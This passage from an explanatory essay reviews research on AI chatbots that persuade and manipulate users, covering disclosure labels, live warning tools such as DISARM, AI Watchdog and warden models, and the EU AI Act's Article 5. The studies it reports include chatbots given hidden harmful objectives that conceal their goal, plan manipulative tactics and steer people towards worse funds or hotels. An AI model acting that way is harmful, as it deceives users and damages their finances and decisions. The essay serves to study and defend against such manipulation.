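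The risk depends on how many bad arguments reach the expert, though, and most experts don't read a random sample of everything written. They read certain journals and listen to certain colleagues, so a million bad arguments on social media may have no effect on a chemist who never sees them. This protection has a weakness, because editors and reviewers also choose papers partly by whether the arguments convince them.

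McKenna is also concerned about who produces the arguments. In an earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025), he argues that a small number of powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", his term for the arguments available to people when they discuss moral, political and social questions. Persuasive AI is cheap to use on a large scale, but building it takes money and technical resources that few organisations have. The paper treats AI as roughly as persuasive as humans. Later experiments against champion debaters have made that assumption out of date, but the argument holds equally well if AI is more persuasive.

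When many groups use AI to argue for incompatible conclusions, an expert can at least notice that all of them sound convincing and become more cautious. Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky only because he could also read other cranks. But if a few companies' models supply most of the arguments and share the same slant, an expert may never get that warning.

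## What protects people from AI manipulation?

Someone else could warn people who can't detect manipulation themselves. The simplest warning is that they are talking to an AI. Other warnings cover what the AI is trying to achieve, or identify manipulative messages as they arrive.

### Labels and statements of intent

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This may stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but it does very little to make the chatbot less persuasive.

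In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

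*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested an AI label in chatbot conversations in the week before the EU rule took effect. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was always instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among the 509 people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among the 494 who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. It rose by only 6.3 points among the 497 who saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

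The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 30 per cent of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. People who read the instructions did learn something new. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

Nobody in the experiment had a neutral conversation, so part of each rise may be ordinary drift. If drift accounted for 3 points of each rise, the disclosure cut the chatbot's real effect from 9.6 points to 3.3, a reduction of about two thirds rather than half.

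The experiment covered one model and one style of persuasion, on policies where AI had already proved persuasive, and the effect may weaken as people get used to such disclosures. A more serious practical problem is that participants read the chatbot's real instructions, whereas a company would write its own disclosure and could leave out the awkward parts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots.

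Even a general warning can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in participants' political attitudes by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

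That is surprising, because a vague hint about hidden balls hardly helped people in the urn experiment. This is probably because those people had to work out a number, whereas someone who hears that a chatbot may be biased can simply change their mind less. If so, the warning would also make them less responsive to good arguments.

Disclosure had much less effect in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. When the chatbot pushed sponsored books without labelling them, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 per cent still did. The difference was not significant, with an interval from a fall of about 12.5 percentage points to a rise of 1. Shoppers may not have minded, since a sponsored book can be good and they had no settled opinion to defend. Maya has no settled opinion to defend either if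 she has never thought about either fund.

Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced sales more than disclosure did. Only 40.7 per cent of people then chose a sponsored book, presumably because the chatbot had to push less hard. A shop might therefore sell more by labelling its promotions than by hiding them.

### Warnings during the conversation

Maya can't tell from a statement at the start of a chat which messages to distrust. Smith and colleagues built a tool called DISARM to identify such messages, and tested it with 488 Americans. Each participant chose a question they might ask a chatbot, for example about managing money. The AI adviser, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging the person towards high-risk financial decisions. Before each reply, it planned which manipulative tactic to use, if any, and which hidden aim that would serve.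 It backed off when the participant resisted.

Participants sent between seven and ten messages. After the adviser's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. After a short tutorial, they saw a small tag under every manipulative reply, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If they clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting them and described the hidden aim. A summary showed the share of replies that contained such tactics.

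The other 250 people talked to the same adviser without any warnings. Their agreement with the harmful belief rose by 15.3 points. Among people who had DISARM, it rose by 3.3 points, which is 78 per cent less. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 8 to 16 points.

People with DISARM also had less trust in the adviser's intentions (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0), but they questioned its motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages. They disputed what it had told them in 28.4 per cent and carried on without resistance in 40.5 per cent. Those who carried on without resistance more often tended to shift further, although people who are easy to persuade may be less inclined to push back.

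No real tool could produce these warnings, because DISARM took them from the adviser's own plan, which nobody running a manipulative chatbot would hand over, and Smith and colleagues had already tried and failed to identify the tactics from the text alone. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings could help rather than how much an available product would. It also can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the opening notice. The notice may account for much of the effect, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning cut persuasion by about half without any tags.

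*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses only the text of a chat. A separate language model reads each exchange, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the model detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. The researchers asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. Of its 28 replies, 10 followed instructions to manipulate. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival.

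Some people could dismiss the dog's warnings, while others had to write a reply before continuing. Two further groups got no live warnings but read a briefing on manipulative patterns beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people.

| Protection | Manipulative replies that people flagged | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|---|
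| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning, written reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the steered suggestions. Half of the people without protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning. Yet the warned group flagged hardly any more messages and didn't report more manipulation afterwards. Noticing manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate. In the open conversation about basic income, by contrast, people recognised the persuasion but changed their minds anyway.

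The groups were too small to reveal modest differences, so the study doesn't show that the briefings failed or that making people write a reply backfires. People may also have noticed more than they flagged, since flagging took an extra click and had no consequences.

### The cost to honest advice

Warnings could also make people ignore good advice, but the experiments with disclosed instructions, general warnings and DISARM didn't include an honest adviser, so they couldn't test this. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which was not significant. This is mildly reassuring, but people can say they trust AI in general and still reject a good recommendation that comes with a warning.

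AI Watchdog mixed manipulative replies with ordinary ones, but it reports compliance only for the suggestions the AI steered people towards, so it does not show whether people also turned down ordinary suggestions. False warnings were frequent enough that they could have done so. In the group that could dismiss warnings, the system flagged about 4 of the 18 ordinary replies and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones. About two thirds of its warnings were correct, but this would fall to about 7 per cent if only 2 per cent of replies were manipulative.

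*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) did include honest advisers. Its 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help, two with an honest adviser and two with a manipulative one. In one decision, very like Maya's, they chose between three funds, and the manipulative broker pushed a worse one with a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and sent them private advice but had no access to the adviser's instructions or reasoning.

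Manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. Honest advisers' success rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation, and it reinforced some people's worries about the worst case. Some of this caution was harmless. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden often offered it only the files it needed.

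The warden may have succeeded where Smith and colleagues' text classifier failed because it didn't have to name the tactic. The manipulative advisers recommended options that looked worse on the information available, so the warden could help by comparing them. This would be much harder if Maya's chatbot showed her four true facts out of ten, because the other six would not be in the conversation.

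Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. If 2 per cent of conversations are manipulative, then in 10,000 conversations a warden with these effects would prevent about 70 bad decisions and deter about 840 good ones. If both mistakes were equally harmful, manipulation would have to affect about 20 per cent of conversations before the warden did more good than harm. The 8.6-point figure comes from a small study, and buying a bad fund is usually worse than being too cautious about a good one, so the real threshold could be a lot lower. Still, it seems more sensible to use a warden with chatbots that are used to sell things than with all chatbots.

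Showing people the correct answers can help them distrust bad advisers without distrusting good ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about subjects like physics and probability with an AI adviser that was consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable one 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent.

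Feedback is often slow or misleading. Maya might wait ten years to find out whether the risky fund suited her, and even then a good result could be luck.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The law can make companies responsible for manipulation instead of leaving users to detect it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. For the ban to apply, a system must use a certain kind of technique, distort someone's behaviour, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm (text reproduced in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, 2025). The Commission published guidelines on the ban that month, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

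Suppose Maya's bank operated in the EU, and its chatbot hid the instruction to sell the risky fund and showed her four true facts, all favourable.

The technique must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Maya reads every word, so nothing is subliminal. Selecting facts to create a false impression is deceptive in the ordinary sense, especially if the app presents the chatbot as an adviser rather than an advocate. But the bank could reply that the facts were true and that it had only asked for sales. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that "purposefully" requires proof of a manipulative purpose, so the Act misses output that is accurate but misleading. This reading may be too strict, because Article 5 also covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour. Flattery that a model learned from users' ratings would be a harder case, since nobody chose the technique.

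The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The case against the bank is stronger on this point, because four selected facts could move Maya from 50 to 96 per cent confidence in the fund. A regulator could test this by comparing customers whose chatbot had the instruction with those whose chatbot didn't. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, which is easier to establish than certainty about one customer.

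The harm must be significant, which the guidelines interpret as a significant adverse effect on someone's health or financial interests. Maya losing £2,500 of her £10,000 savings might qualify. The harm only has to be reasonably likely, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for the market to fall. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that harm can also build up over time, which could matter for someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening. But if the chatbot manipulated Maya into a fund that was a reasonable choice for her, Article 5 probably wouldn't apply. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, so it doesn't prohibit process harm by itself.

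It is therefore unclear whether Article 5 prohibits the covert adviser, mainly because its technique and the harm it causes may not meet the Article's criteria. But the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* stress that a system the Act allows can still break other EU laws, such as those on consumer protection.

Under the guidelines, the company that supplies the chatbot should also build in proportionate safeguards against manipulation likely to cause significant harm, and its terms should forbid customers like the bank from using the system for such manipulation. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before a product goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

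Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 yet, so nobody knows how strictly courts will interpret its conditions.

### Small harms to many people

A threshold of significant harm can exclude manipulation that costs each person very little. Suppose the bank's chatbot steers a million customers into a fund that is just as good as the alternative but costs each of them an extra £50 a year in fees. Together they lose £50 million a year, although hardly any of them suffers significant harm. Article 5 mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a court might add the losses together, but this is unsettled.

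The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is better suited to harms on this scale. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The concern is that a model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers are supposed to test for this before anyone is harmed.

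However, the code applies to the company that developed the model, not to a bank that only uses it. It lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and their thresholds for manipulation are still vague. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced any penalty over manipulation since then.

Even a strict threshold would be hard to enforce for small changes in opinion. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion moved views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. No individual could show that a shift of that size had harmed them. A tester who simply compared two groups would need about 13,600 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces that number, but the test would still have to be far larger than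 most persuasion experiments. A company with millions of users could easily run one, but an outside regulator would probably need its help.
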